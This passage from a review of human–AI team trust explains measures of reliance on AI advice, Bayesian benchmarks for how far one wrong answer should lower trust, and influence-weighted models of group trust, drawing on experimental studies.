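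*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two other measures, based on the decisions people make after seeing the AI's advice. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all decisions that match the AI's answer. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. The switch fraction is a better sign of reliance, because a team that knows the same facts as the AI will have a high agreement fraction even if it ignores the advice.

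For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far a team moves towards the advice. The *weight of advice* is the distance from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Suppose a team guesses that a day on Jupiter lasts 14 hours, an agent says 10, and the team submits 11. The team has moved three of the four hours between its guess and the advice, so the weight is 0.75. On a multiple-choice question, a team either switches or does not, so the switch fraction is enough.

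Any of these measures could fall because a team has started rejecting bad advice, good advice or both.

### Two ratios that separate good and bad advice

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for measuring reliance on AI advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Both ratios exclude cases where the advice matches the first answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the first ratio and nine used the second.

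Suppose a team sees agent A's answer to every question, for 20 rounds before an error and 20 rounds after it. In each set of 20, the agent is right 14 times and the team's first answer is right 10 times. Both are right on six questions, only the agent is right on eight, only the team is right on four, and both give the same wrong answer on two. Before the error, the team switches to the agent's right answer on six of the eight questions and keeps its own right answer on one of the four. After the error, it switches on four of the eight and keeps its own answer on three of the four.

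| Measure | 20 rounds before | 20 rounds after |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 17 of 20 (85%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Switch fraction | 9 of 12 (75%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Correct final answers | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The team now avoids two more wrong answers but gives up two more right ones, so its score stays the same. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the error had no effect.

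Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To beat the AI, the team must correct more wrong AI answers than the number of right ones it rejects. The team corrects one wrong answer and rejects two right ones before the error, then corrects three and rejects four afterwards. Both times it gets 13 answers right, one fewer than the AI alone.

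A team that reached 100% on both ratios would get 18 questions right, but this may be impossible. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if people cannot detect any pattern in an AI's errors, they should always follow an AI that is more accurate than they are. The team would then get 14 questions right with a relative self-reliance of zero, so low relative self-reliance is not necessarily a fault. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a more realistic benchmark, the best performance possible from combining the information in the person's and the AI's predictions.

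Twenty rounds also provide little evidence about a single team, because relative self-reliance depends on only four cases in each set. A team that kept its own answer half the time in both sets would show a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 29% of the time.

The problem would be worse in the quiz experiment because a typical team got only about five answers from agents in 20 rounds, so researchers would have to pool many teams. Even then, a team that has lost trust may ask for help only on the questions it finds hardest, so the cases before and after the error would not be comparable. The ratios also leave out correct advice that the team never asked for, so researchers also need the consultation rate.

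### What counts as a group's first answer

Both ratios depend on the team's first answer, but the divided team in the planet quiz did not clearly have one. If the most common answer counts as the first answer, the team started with Jupiter, and adopting Saturn lowers its relative self-reliance. If the analyst weights the answers by influence centrality, and the member who chose Saturn has more influence than the two who chose Jupiter combined, the team started with Saturn. The agent then only confirmed that answer, so the case counts toward neither ratio. The case also counts toward neither ratio if a first answer requires all four members to agree.

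Researchers can avoid choosing a rule by having the group agree on a guess before it sees any advice, as Gor and colleagues did in the trivia tournament. But this may change the behaviour they want to measure. Schemmer and colleagues warn that individuals who answer first may become anchored to their answer, and suggest that this could explain why people in their experiment so rarely switched to correct advice. A group that has argued before agreeing on an answer might be even more reluctant to change it.

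The teams in the quiz experiment made no joint guess before consulting an agent, so an analyst would have to use the answers that members first recorded alone. A reasonable default is to use the most common answer and exclude ties, as long as the analyst chooses the rule before seeing the results and checks whether other rules lead to the same conclusion.

### Isolating the effect of one error

Comparing trust ratings from the 20 rounds before an error with those from the 20 rounds after it also captures the effects of everything else that happened in those rounds. To isolate the error's effect, an analyst can renumber each team's rounds so that the error is round 0, whether it came on question 9 or question 31. The analyst can then average the ratings across teams for each round and compare them with ratings from rounds where the agent was right.

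The two kinds of round may still differ in difficulty, because AI agents often make more mistakes on hard questions. Raees and Papangelis report that researchers often ignore difficulty, even though people who lack expertise rely more on AI as a task becomes more complex. If several hard questions follow an error, a team could therefore keep consulting the AI often even as its trust falls. An analyst can estimate difficulty from the share of people who answer a question correctly on their own, then compare the AI's errors only with its correct answers to equally hard questions.

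The invented ratings below show why this matters. They are based on the assumption that members give an agent more credit for answering a hard question correctly than for answering an easy one correctly.

| Agent's answer in round 0 | Rating before | Rating just after | Three rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hard question | 74 | 60 | 67 |
| Right, hard question | 74 | 79 | 77 |
| Right, easy question | 74 | 75 | 75 |

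Just after the error, the trust rating is 19 points lower than it would have been if the agent had answered an equally hard question correctly. The difference would be only 15 points if the comparison were with correct answers to easy questions. Three rounds later, the difference on hard questions is 10 points, so a survey taken then would measure only about half of the initial effect.

The quiz experiment has no round-by-round ratings, but its five-question blocks provide nearly as much detail because a team consulted agents only about 1.3 times per block. If an agent answered only once in a block, an analyst could trace the change in its rating to that answer. If a team asked at random times and always chose the same agent, this would be possible in about half of the blocks in which that agent answered. If the team divided its consultations evenly among the four agents, it would be possible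 in about 87% of such blocks for each agent.

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if it reports only averages. The National Academies committee notes that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, and that differences between people, such as their general tendency to trust, do not explain the split well. If half of a team's members lower their trust rating by 28 points and the rest keep theirs the same, the average fall is 14 points, even though no member's rating fell by that amount.

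### Teams rated after each of three missions

Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, measured trust in teams of two people and an AI teammate after each of three missions. Someone working for the researchers secretly played the AI, which behaved either ethically or unethically during the missions. Participants rated their trust in the AI and in their human teammate, including how confident they were in each, how much they felt they needed to monitor them and how much they feared them.

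Unethical behaviour affected nearly all these ratings. By the third mission, trust in the AI teammate had returned to its level after the first mission. A single survey at the end would have missed this change. But the first ratings came after the teammate had acted, so the return does not show that trust recovered to its level before any violation.

In a related experiment, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (*Towards Ethical AI*, 2024) put 40 teams, each made up of two people and an autonomous teammate, through three missions. They measured trust in the team, the autonomous teammate and the human teammate separately. Teams with an unethical autonomous teammate had lower trust in that teammate and in the team. A questionnaire about the AI alone would have missed the difference in team trust.

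Both studies collected ratings from individual members of real groups. But they tested ethical violations rather than wrong answers, and people may respond differently to the two. In the 2023 study, members' trust was not significantly related to their individual performance, whereas earlier studies of competence failures in human-AI teams had found a relationship.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

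Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. The studies they reviewed use many measures, so it is hard to say how often ratings and behaviour do not match.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people working individually judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first without help and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about half of them. Some also saw which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% in this group, compared with 29.6% for people who saw only the advice, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The two groups' trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7. Relative self-reliance was also similar, at about 70%.

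People who trusted the AI more accepted only slightly more of its right advice and resisted only slightly less of its wrong advice (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05). However, participants rated their trust only once, at the end, and did not learn during the 16 main tasks whether the AI had been right. Trust ratings and behaviour might be more closely linked after an error that everyone has seen.

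The measures in Bhat and colleagues' study agreed with each other more closely. The students in their study worked with three versions of the AI agent, one of which adapted its recommendations to each student's preferences. Scores on Muir's questionnaire and the number of times students followed the recommendations both differed between this version and the other two. The average of the site-by-site ratings differed clearly between this version and only one of the others. With only 12 students, that discrepancy between the measures could easily be due to chance.

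The pilot-selection study by Zercher and colleagues allows a rough comparison between acceptance of AI recommendations and trust ratings in groups. Teams accepted the fully informed chatbot's recommendation almost twice as often as the partly informed chatbot's, but their members' average trust ratings differed by only about a quarter of a point. The two chatbots recommended different candidates, so members could reject a recommendation because of the facts about the candidate while trusting the chatbot about as much as before.

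## How far one wrong answer should lower trust in an agent, and how far it does

When a member's rating of an agent falls by 15 points after a wrong answer, researchers need a benchmark for how large a fall the error justified, and probability theory provides one. The evidence on how far trust actually falls comes almost entirely from experiments on individuals, so it shows how one member might react before the team discusses the error.

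### What one answer is worth as evidence

A quiz team member who has never used agent A can still estimate how likely each possible accuracy is. Bayes' rule updates those probabilities after each right or wrong answer. An accuracy becomes more likely if an agent that accurate would often have produced the result, and less likely if it would rarely have done so. Ye and colleagues used this rule in one of their models of the quiz teams. The members knew that every agent was right at least half the time, so the model starts with every accuracy from 50% to 100% equally likely. The expected accuracy, the average of these possibilities, is therefore 75% at the start.

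Under the rule, one right answer raises the expected accuracy to 77.8%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 66.7%. The fall is three times the rise, even though the calculation is not biased against AI.

The same pattern holds for other starting points. Let *m* be the expected accuracy and *v* the variance of the possible accuracies, which measures how unsure the member is. After a right answer, each possible accuracy *a* counts in proportion to *a*. After a wrong answer, it counts in proportion to 1 − *a*. Averaging the possible accuracies with these new weights gives the revised expectation:

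- after a right answer, (*m*² + *v*) / *m* = *m* + *v*/*m*
- after a wrong answer, (*m* − *m*² − *v*) / (1 − *m*) = *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*)

In the quiz, *m* is 0.75 and *v* is about 0.021, so the rise after a right answer is 0.021/0.75, or 2.8 points, and the fall after a wrong one is 0.021/0.25, or 8.3 points. The fall is always *m*/(1 − *m*) times the rise. It is one and a half times as large for an agent that the member expects to be right 60% of the time, and nine times as large for one expected to be right 90% of the time, because a wrong answer from that agent is much more surprising than a right one. So if the member expected the agent to be right more often than not, trust that falls faster than it rises is not by itself a sign of bias.

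The number of points the member should take off depends on *v*, which usually shrinks as evidence accumulates. The table applies the rule to the quiz agents.

| Agent's record so far | Expected accuracy | After one more right answer | After one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 3 right | 82.7% | 84.7% | 73.1% |
| 10 right | 91.7% | 92.3% | 84.7% |
| 15 right, 5 wrong | 73.1% | 74.1% | 70.2% |

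A wrong answer from an agent with a long, mixed record should lower trust in it by only about 3 points. A perfect record protects an agent less than it seems to, because the member's expectation has risen along with the evidence. If an agent has given at most three answers, as was typical in the quiz, and all of them were right, a first error justifies a fall of 8 to 10 points.

Since no agent in the quiz was right less than half the time, no run of errors could justify a rating below 50% from a member who believed what the researchers had said. Any such rating in the quiz records would be clear evidence of overreaction, even if the member's earlier opinion of the agent were unknown.

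The benchmark assumes that an agent's accuracy stays the same. If the agent might have changed, for example after a software update, a wrong answer is also evidence of a change, so a larger fall in trust can be reasonable.

### Separate weights for successes and failures

Bayes' rule already produces an asymmetry between successes and failures, so researchers have to separate it from people's own reactions to tell whether they react to failures more strongly than the benchmark allows. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, did this with a model that gives successes and failures different weights. They tested it on existing data from 39 people, who each worked alone. Participants steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with help from an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their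 trust after each of 100 trials.

The model predicts trust as α/(α + β), where α is a running total for good experiences and β is one for bad experiences. Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight *w*f to β. Guo and Yang estimated both weights and the starting values of α and β for each person.

Suppose someone starts with α = 3 and β = 1, so that trust is 75%. If both weights are 1, a success raises trust to 4/5, or 80%, and a failure lowers it to 3/5, or 60%. The fall is three times the rise, as in the benchmark. If failures have a weight of 2, one failure lowers trust to 3/6, or 50%, which is 10 points below the benchmark result.

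Guo and Yang found that failures had more weight than successes in most people's trust. This is better evidence of overreaction than a steep fall in trust alone, because trust would have fallen steeply even if failures and successes had equal weight.

Unequal weights also keep trust from matching the detector's accuracy, even after long experience. If the detector is right a share *r* of the time, then in the model, trust eventually settles at *r* × *w*ₛ / (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*f). With equal weights, this equals *r*. Guo and Yang illustrate their model with a weight of 50 for failures and 20 for successes. Someone with those weights would end up with 78% trust in a detector that was right 90% of the time, and 48% trust in one that was right 70% of the time.

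However, participants were rating their trust, which is not quite the same as estimating accuracy. A person who thinks a missed threat would be disastrous might reasonably report 78% trust in a detector they know is 90% reliable. Participants also rated the detector's reliability after each trial, and fitting the model to those ratings would be a more direct test. Another limitation is that the model treats a missed threat and a false alarm as the same kind of failure.

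Guo and Yang's model gave predictions that were off by 0.072 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. But it did not fit everyone. Some people's ratings swung widely throughout, and four people reported very low trust almost all the time. A wrong answer from the agent could hardly lower those four people's trust, which is another reason not to rely on averages alone.

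### What people believed after seeing an algorithm err

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes algorithm aversion as a greater loss of trust than Bayesian updating would suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues, whose work is behind that description, did not include a Bayesian benchmark, but they reported enough about people's expectations for a rough check.

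Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with a total of 2,367 people. In three studies, participants predicted business students' performance as a percentile of their class. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. In most of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see results for the model's forecasts, the human's, both or neither. Those who saw results saw them for 10 or 15 forecasts. Everyone then chose whether the model or a human, usually themselves, would make the forecasts that determined their bonus.

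The model was more accurate in every study. On the airline task, people's average error was nearly twice as large as the model's. Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it.

The table compares people who had seen no results with people who had seen only the results for the forecaster in question. The actual percentages in the student task were calculated from the average bonuses, because each of ten forecasts earned $1 if it was within 5 percentiles.

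| Estimate | No results seen | Results seen | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student forecasts within 5 percentiles, model | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Student forecasts within 5 percentiles, self | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| States ranked exactly right out of 50, model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| States ranked exactly right out of 50, self | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Average error in state ranks, model | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
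| Average error in state ranks, self | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

On the first four rows, people started out far too optimistic. Seeing results brought their expectations closer to the truth, but they were still too high. The number of exact rankings participants expected fell by half, both for the model and for themselves. The drop was larger for the model (15, compared with 8) because they had expected more of it to begin with.

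Participants were less accurate about the model's average error. Those who had seen no results already overestimated it slightly. Those who had seen only the model's results gave a higher estimate, but not significantly higher. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own put the error at 6.5 ranks, which was significantly higher than the estimate from those who had seen no results, and further from the truth. People may have judged correctly that the model was rarely perfect while exaggerating how far off it usually was.

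People's overreaction is clearer in their choices than in their beliefs. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to rank a state perfectly. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model's results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. A loss of trust in the model's accuracy therefore explains only part of people's aversion to it.

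These studies did not measure the effect of a single wrong answer. Participants saw a series of numerical forecasts, most of which were at least slightly off, and gave their estimates afterwards. A quiz agent's answer is either right or wrong, and a team may react to the first wrong one in a way that an average over 15 forecasts would not show.

### Comparing errors by AI agents and by people

A steeper fall in trust for an AI agent than for a person is also hard to interpret without knowing what people expected of each. In the model that Ye and colleagues used, every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first for a human teammate, and every accuracy from 50% to 100% for an agent. A first wrong answer should then lower a teammate's expected accuracy from 50% to 33%, which is twice the fall for an agent. A team that lowered its trust in both by the same number of points would be misjudging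 at least one of them.

In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) compared people's trust in partners presented as an AI, a human or a social robot. They recruited 258 people online and analysed data from 156. Each person did mental arithmetic or identified emotions in photographs of faces, and saw one partner's answers. The partner answered 12 problems correctly, then 12 incorrectly, then 12 correctly. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every four problems.

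The researchers measured the fall in trust by comparing the last rating before the errors with the first rating after they began. The "difference value" was lower for the AI than for the human, but the paper does not say which rating they subtracted from which, so "lower" could mean a steeper fall or a shallower one. A steeper fall is the more likely reading, because the researchers conclude that human-like features might reduce under-trust. The robot's ratings were generally between those of the AI and the human.

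Even on that reading, the result is weak evidence of a double standard. People had trusted the AI more than the human while both were answering correctly, and under the benchmark, trust should fall further for the more trusted partner when the evidence is equally strong. The first rating in the error block also came after four wrong answers. A person who started out considering every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely would expect 93% accuracy after 12 right answers and 72% after four more that were wrong. But four straight errors after a perfect run should also make people suspect that the partner had changed, as it had, which would justify a much larger fall in trust.

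People may also lose less trust in an AI after a mistake if they blame someone else for it. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a human expert who worked with AI support. When the expert failed, participants trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI did not change detectably. Because the mistake was the expert's, the experiment does not show how people would react if the expert had accepted a wrong answer from the AI.

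### Ratings before and after one failure

An experiment with a robot that delivered materials is more like the quiz because people rated their trust after each event. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports average trust of 65.3 out of 100 when participants had only read about the robot. Average trust rose to 76.5 after the robot completed a delivery, then fell to 57.0 after it failed one.

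The fall of 19.5 points was not necessarily an overreaction, even though it was much larger than the rise of 11.2. The size of the rise shows that people were open to new evidence, so they should also react strongly to a failure. If the ratings are read as probabilities, a Bayesian whose trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after one success would then drop to about 57.8 after one failure, less than a point above the actual average. This calculation is rough because it treats an average as one person's belief, and because the happy face the robot displayed after its success may have added to the rise.

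Other experiments report a large effect but too little information to judge whether it is excessive. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), about 520 people rated an automated investment adviser after learning that an investment had succeeded or failed. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations lower after a failure than after a success, but this gap combines a fall in trust after failures with a rise after successes. A sound adviser will sometimes recommend an investment that loses money, so one loss is weak evidence that its advice is bad, and a reaction this strong may be excessive. Showing that would require knowing how often people had expected the adviser to succeed.

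### Evidence that people react too little

Biswas and colleagues compared people's reactions with a benchmark based on the participants' own starting beliefs. Each of the 240 participants worked alone with a simulated AI assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten trials of each. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

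Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong. These replies showed how firmly they held their initial belief. Suppose someone starts at 75% and expects to move to 80% after a right answer or 60% after a wrong one. A Bayesian would update by these amounts if the 75% were based on four earlier answers. The researchers used this equivalent number of answers to calculate how far the person's belief should move after every later trial.

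On average, people adjusted their trust in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The estimated ratio of actual to Bayesian changes was 0.52, and it stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 when the researchers handled unusable replies differently. A person whose trust should have dropped from 75% to 60% after an error would have dropped only to about 67%.

The true under-reaction may be smaller, because people's answers about hypothetical outcomes are imprecise, and imprecision in the predicted changes lowers the estimated ratio. The ratio also combines reactions to right and wrong answers. People could, for example, have moved 40% of the Bayesian distance after successes and 70% after failures, which would agree with Guo and Yang's finding that failures weigh more. Biswas and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a general tendency to overreact, but it does not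 rule out a stronger response to errors than to correct answers.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) looked at whether people changed their answers after talking to an AI assistant that disagreed with them. Over four trials with feedback, the share of disagreements in which the assistant persuaded them rose from 80% to 95% for a helpful assistant, but fell from 77% to 54% for a mixed one and from 56% to 35% for an unhelpful one. But on a final trial, the unhelpful assistant persuaded people 61% of the time.

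This suggests that the assistant's poor record had not destroyed participants' trust, though persuasion also depends on other things. Participants were less confident in their own answers on the final trial, and people with less confidence were easier to persuade. They may also have found the assistant's argument convincing while doubting the assistant. The conversation did not improve their accuracy on that trial, which was 51% before it and 47% after.

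### Early and late errors

If a team member updates by Bayes' rule and assumes the agent's accuracy is constant, the timing of an error affects trust along the way but not its final level. Suppose a quiz agent gives nine right answers and one wrong one. If the error comes first, the member's estimate of the agent's accuracy drops from 75% to 66.7% and then climbs to 83.6%. If it comes last, the estimate climbs from 75% to 91.0% and then drops to 83.6%.

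A permanent loss of trust after an early error would therefore be a sign of bias, but a larger immediate drop than a later error would cause might not be. Guo and Yang suggest that a first failure can lower trust substantially while a failure after long experience may not, and in their data most people's trust varied at first and then settled. This agrees with the benchmark. However, their model could not detect a permanent loss of trust from an early error, because its predictions depend only on the number of successes and failures, not their order.

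The robot experiment provides a small counterexample. In a second task, average trust fell from 74.2 after a success to 54.1 after a failure, a slightly larger drop than after the first failure. By the rough calculation used for the first task, trust should have fallen by only about 12 points, given the evidence people had by then. People may have treated the new task as a fresh start, which would be reasonable if performance on one task does little to predict performance on the other. They may also have given too much weight to the latest event, a habit that Biswas and colleagues note in other research on how people revise beliefs.

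### Errors on easy questions and confident errors

A team may find it harder to forgive an agent for missing a question that every member could have answered. This reaction is justified if weak agents fail on easy questions much more often than strong ones do. Suppose strong agents answer 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while weak agents answer 80% and 40%. If a member initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, a wrong answer to a hard question should lower the member's estimate that it is strong from 50% to 40%. A wrong answer to an easy question should lower that estimate from 50% to 9%.

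The calculation changes if the questions people find easy are not the ones an AI is most likely to get right. Each quiz agent's chance of being right was the same on every question, so a mistake on an easy question was no stronger evidence of low accuracy than a mistake on an obscure one. A team member who lowered their trust more after the easy question would have been overreacting.

The evidence is mixed on whether people lose more trust when an agent fails at a task they find easy. A 2006 paper by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, which Maehigashi and colleagues cite, concluded that such failures undermine trust in automated aids. Maehigashi and colleagues' own participants found the arithmetic much easier than the emotion recognition, but the researchers report no difference between the tasks in how far trust fell. The participants' partners got every problem in the error block wrong, which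 may have mattered more than how easy any one problem was.

An agent's stated confidence also affects how much an error should lower trust in it. Suppose a member thinks an agent's stated confidence is equally likely to be accurate or inflated. When the agent claims to be 90% sure, it is right 90% of the time if its confidence is accurate and 60% of the time if it is inflated. One error at that level lowers the chance that its confidence is accurate from 50% to 20%, so the member should now expect its 90% claims to be right 66% of the time, down from 75%. An error made when the agent claimed to be 60% sure would give the member much less reason to doubt its 90% claims.

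Guo and Yang, Biswas and colleagues, and Maehigashi and colleagues did not vary how confident the AI appeared, so their results cannot show whether people make this distinction. The trivia team that muted its agent after the confident "Willy Wonka" answer reacted as expected, but that is one decision by one team, and the team may have muted the agent because the answer was absurd.

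## How members' separate judgements become the group's trust

After an AI agent gives a wrong answer, the four members of a quiz team may lower their ratings of it by different amounts, but they still have to decide together whether to ask it again. Averaging the four ratings to sum up the team's view counts each member equally, although some members usually have more influence on a group's decisions than others.

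### Weighting each rating by influence

Ye and colleagues weighted each member's rating of an agent by that member's influence centrality. They calculated centrality from the surveys in which members divided 100 chips among the team. The four members' divisions form the rows of a matrix, W. The table shows an invented example.

| Chips given by | To Ruth | To Omar | To Lena | To Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
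| Ruth | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Omar | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Lena | 30 | 15 | 50 | 5 |
| Tom | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Influence centrality** | **0.4** | **0.3** | **0.2** | **0.1** |

A member's centrality is the share of chips they receive, weighted by each giver's own centrality. Ruth's is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.4. The centralities that satisfy this rule for everyone and add up to 1 form the normalised left eigenvector of W. Tom receives an average of 15 chips, but his centrality is only 0.1 because he gives many of those chips to himself and the more influential members give him few.

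The calculation is based on a model of discussion that DeGroot published in 1974. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, using their own row of chips as the weights. The opinions converge, and a member's centrality is the weight of their original opinion in the final shared opinion.

The group's appraisal of agent *j* is *d*₁*r*₁ⱼ + *d*₂*r*₂ⱼ + *d*₃*r*₃ⱼ + *d*₄*r*₄ⱼ, where *d*ᵢ is member *i*'s centrality and *r*ᵢⱼ is that member's rating of the agent. If all four members rate an agent at 0.8 and two of them drop to 0.5 after an error, the group's appraisal falls by 0.3 times those two members' combined centrality, assuming the centralities stay the same.

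| Who lowers their rating | Group's appraisal | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ruth and Omar, the most influential | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Lena and Tom, the least influential | 0.71 | 0.65 |

This difference can change whether the team asks an agent. Under the quiz's scoring rules, asking raises the team's expected score only if the agent is over 20 percentage points more accurate than the team's own best answer. If the members thought their best answer had a 45% chance of being right, they would ask an agent with a group appraisal of 0.71 but not one with 0.59. The difference also affects calibration. If the agent is really right 70% of the time, the group's trust is about 1 point too high when Lena and Tom lose confidence and 11 points too low when Ruth and Omar do, even though the four individual ratings are off by the same average amount in both cases.

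The formula is a plausible description of group trust, but the quiz experiment did not confirm it. Ye and colleagues did not compare it with a plain mean. They compared the whole influence model with their Bayesian model, which ignores both the chips and the members' ratings. The influence model was worse at predicting whether teams would answer or consult an agent, with an average loss of 1.14, compared with 1.08 for the Bayesian model and 2.08 for random guessing. On another measure of loss, the influence model did slightly better. The chips also measured influence over quiz answers, and a member whom the others follow on history questions might have little say over which agent to ask.

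In DeGroot's model, if one person keeps all 100 chips and the others give that person even a few, that person's centrality is 1, because everyone else eventually adopts that person's unchanging opinion. Askarisichani and colleagues found that someone had kept all their chips in 6 of the 279 sets of survey answers in the 2020 experiment, but such a person is unlikely to have really decided everything.

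The quiz rules required all four members to choose the same agent, so Tom could block a consultation by holding out, despite his centrality of 0.1. For a team with a stubborn sceptic, the lowest rating might predict its decisions better than any average.

### Where influence comes from

In the 2020 experiment, members gave more chips to teammates who were more accurate and to those who were more confident. Askarisichani and colleagues measured confidence by how many chips people kept for themselves. Teammates' confidence correlated with the chips they received (r = 0.22), but less strongly than their accuracy did. When the researchers considered both together, each extra 10 percentage points of accuracy went with about 1.7 more chips from each teammate, and each extra 10 chips kept went with about 1.1 more.

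These effects are small. The researchers estimated from accuracy alone that a member who was right on 70% of questions would get about 27 of a teammate's 100 chips, and one who was right on 36% about 20. Real teams probably divided influence more evenly than the team in the example. With centralities of 0.30, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.21, the group's appraisal would be 0.63 if the two most influential members lost confidence and 0.67 if the other two did. A plain mean would then be a good approximation, except when a decision was close.

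Most teams still had a recognised leader. In about 74% of teams, all four members agreed by the last survey on who was most influential. That person's reaction to an error could matter more than the chips indicate if the others wait to hear it before giving their own views.

Confidence may matter most early on. Askarisichani and colleagues tested whether changes in one measure helped to predict later changes in another. Confidence seemed to affect a person's influence slightly sooner than accuracy did, but within ten questions accuracy had become more important. The test used only nine surveys per person, and one measure can help to predict another without causing it. If the pattern is real, a team whose agent makes a mistake early on would still be listening to whoever sounds surest, and that could be a member who is sure the agent is useless.

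Neither source of influence is the same as skill at judging AI agents. A person who knows a lot of trivia may recognise more of an agent's wrong answers but still misjudge how often it is right.

### Disagreement within the team, and trust in the team

A single figure for the group's trust also doesn't show how much its members disagree. A team whose members all rate their trust in an agent at 0.65 has the same mean as a team split evenly between 0.5 and 0.8. In *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush (2023) propose describing a team's trust in an AI by both its average and its *dispersion*, the spread of the members' trust. They cite evidence that widely dispersed trust harms the performance of human teams, and expect a team divided over an AI to find it harder to agree on whether to follow its advice.

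Some of the researchers they cite argue that a team-level measure is meaningful only if members largely agree. On that view, a team whose members are split between trust levels of 0.5 and 0.8 has no shared level of trust, even though the influence model would still calculate a number for it. Such splits may be common after an error if trust forms the two clusters that the National Academies committee describes.

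Disagreement can also help a team. Nols and colleagues expect it to do less harm in teams with *psychological safety*, the belief that members can speak up without being embarrassed or punished. In such a team, the two people who chose Jupiter could explain why they doubted the agent, and the others could judge whether those doubts apply to its next answer. In a less safe team, they might keep quiet, leaving the disagreement unresolved. Nols and colleagues present no data to test these predictions.

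A team's trust in an agent is also different from its trust in itself. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, distinguish *interpersonal trust*, a member's trust in a particular human or AI teammate, from *team trust*, the trust that members share in the team as a whole. Interpersonal trust depends partly on a teammate's reliability and competence and partly on feelings and social bonds. In their account, members first judge how trustworthy a teammate is and how similar the teammate is to them. Those judgements shape their trust in that teammate, which then shapes their trust in the team.

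Georganta and Ulfert tested this account on 247 teams of two and 106 teams of three. In the first experiment, pairs of students planned a fitness app by text chat, and some believed their partner, another student, was an AI. People saw a supposed AI partner as less trustworthy than a human one and so trusted it less. In the teams of three, the researchers found no difference in team trust between teams with and without an AI member. In both kinds of team, members who saw a teammate as more trustworthy and more similar to themselves trusted that teammate more, and this went with higher trust in the team.

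An AI's error could plausibly have the same sequence of effects, lowering members' view of the AI's competence, then their trust in it, and finally their trust in the team. But these experiments varied who was in the team, not whether the AI was right. Schelble and colleagues provide closer evidence from missions in which an AI teammate's unethical behaviour lowered trust in both the AI and the team.

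### How one member's distrust reaches another

Members may also learn about an agent from one another. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), short for "trust inference and propagation", extends Guo and Yang's trust model to teams with several people and several robots. As in the earlier model, a person's trust is α/(α + β), where α represents good experiences and β represents bad ones. The new model adds *indirect experience*, which a person gains by hearing how much a teammate trusts the robot.

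If the teammate's trust is lower than the person's own, β rises by

*k* × (trust in the teammate) × (own trust in the robot − teammate's trust in the robot).

If the teammate's trust is higher, α rises by a similar amount. *k* measures how strongly the person reacts to such reports, and it can differ between good and bad reports.

Suppose Lena has α = 8 and β = 2 for an agent, so her trust in it is 0.8. Omar has used the agent without her and tells her that his trust in it is 0.5, which is 0.3 lower than hers. If *k* is 5 and her trust in Omar is 0.9, β rises by 5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.35, to 3.35, and her trust in the agent falls to 8/11.35, or about 0.70.

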